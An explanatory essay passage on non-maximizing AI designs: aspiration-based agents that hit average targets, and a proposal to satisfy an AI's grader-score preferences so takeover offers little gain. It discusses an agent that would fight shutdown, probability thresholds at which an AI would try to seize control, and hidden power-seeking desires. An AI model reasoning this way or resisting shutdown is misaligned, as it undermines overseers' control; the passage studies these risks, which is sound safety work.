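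Sometimes no single action meets the target. If an agent aiming for an average of 6 apples can only choose between a shop that sells at most 4 and a picking crew whose members must take at least 8, it tosses a coin between 4 and 8. In general, the agent first picks an action freely. If that action would move the average off target, the agent mixes in another that corrects it, keeping the first action as likely as the target allows.

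This works because the agent can always achieve the target it passes down, and because the targets for the possible next situations average out to the current one. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up inside the aspiration set if that was possible at the start. The proof requires a correct model with finitely many states and no way to return to an earlier state.

With several quantities, the achievable totals form a complicated shape. The algorithm works inside a simpler shape with one more corner than there are quantities, such as a triangle for two, and shifts and shrinks the targets to fit. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, and polynomially with the number of quantities. The researchers couldn't prove a limit on the time needed to find the corners, but their experiments suggest it is manageable.

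Each corner results from a particular policy. When there is only one quantity, the two corners come from the policies that maximize and minimize it. The agent therefore computes a maximizing policy, but it follows that policy only if its target is at the top of the range.

The guarantee covers averages, not what happens on any one occasion, so the agent could still meet its target by mixing extreme actions, like Armstrong's agents that keep expected utility within a range. What matters for safety is how the agent chooses among the many policies that meet its target. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria:

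- *Variance*: prefer actions that keep the total close to its expected value.
- *Default behavior*: prefer actions similar to what people or other agents do in the same task.
- *Disordering potential*: avoid situations from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, if it malfunctioned or tried to.

Simple criteria that sound moderate can lead to extreme actions. Suppose an agent has a week to gather 14 apples and can gather or eat up to six a day. If it always keeps its remaining target as close as possible to the middle of the achievable range, it gathers the maximum of six on each of the first two days. If it instead keeps each day's change as small as possible, it does nothing for four days, gathers two on the fifth, and then has to gather six on each of the last two. Both criteria fail because they don't take enough of the future into account. Disordering potential does,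 and a program can still compute it step by step.

The researchers also advise against minimizing any of these criteria, since that would bring back the problem they want to avoid. Instead, the agent sums the criteria into a loss $g(a)$ for each action and chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\beta g(a)}$. If two actions have losses of 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 1, it picks the safer one 73 percent of the time. A large $\beta$ brings this close to minimizing the loss, and a $\beta$ of zero ignores the criteria. Like Taylor, they think choosing at random among adequate actions gives some protection, because an action chosen this way is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. But they don't want to rely on randomness alone, because harmful ways to meet a target may not be rare.

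As with Armstrong's agents, an upper limit on the aspiration stops the agent from becoming a maximizer that would exceed that limit. With an aspiration of "at least this much", the agent starts out as a kind of satisficer, but the targets it passes down to later situations may shrink and exclude the maximum. Neither version stops the agent from launching a helper that goes to extremes to hit the target exactly, because the design doesn't count what other agents maximize.

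One critic of the project thought the danger lies in conflicting goals, not in maximizing. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still fight anyone who could shut it down. The reply was that an AI's goals come from the tasks people give it, so the conflict is ultimately between people. It added that the most powerful systems may need a human jury to approve their plans. This reply assumes that the system adopts the goal it is given, which requires designers to write the decision procedure themselves and keep it separate from whatever the system learns. A language model is a single trained network with no such separate part. The corrected version of the paper, from February 2025, mentions preliminary experiments that replaced part of the calculation of one quantity with reinforcement learning.

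### Keeping an AI's preferences satisfied

A more recent proposal uses satiable goals for a different purpose, which is to leave an AI with little to gain from taking control. It doesn't make the AI search any less hard. Training may leave an AI with a preference that nobody intended but that is easy to satisfy, such as wanting a grader to give its work a high score. Developers could satisfy that preference by giving the AI nearly the full score on every task unless they caught it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work.

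Suppose the AI values a full score at 1 and no score at 0, and expects to get nothing if it tries to take control and fails. If developers promise it 0.99 and it fully trusts them, trying to take control is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99 percent. If it thinks they are 80 percent likely to keep their promise, that threshold falls to about 79 percent. An AI that expected only 0.3 from honest work would try to take control if the chance of success were above 30 percent.

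Developers would first have to find out the AI's preferences, for instance by offering it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble for something better. Two informal test conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were too few to settle whether it has such preferences. The model mostly denied having them, though in one conversation it accepted a donation to charity.

By the same arithmetic, an AI that maximizes a capped goal still wants the last hundredth, so the guarantee fails once the AI is almost certain that it could take control. The proposal's author accepts that it wouldn't restrain systems vastly more powerful than people. Satisfying one preference can also give the others more influence. If an AI mostly wants high scores but has a small, hidden desire for long-term power, guaranteeing the scores leaves that desire driving much of its behavior, though the AI still has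 a reason not to get caught. A satisfied AI might also put less effort into its work, and developers would then be tempted to withhold what it wants.
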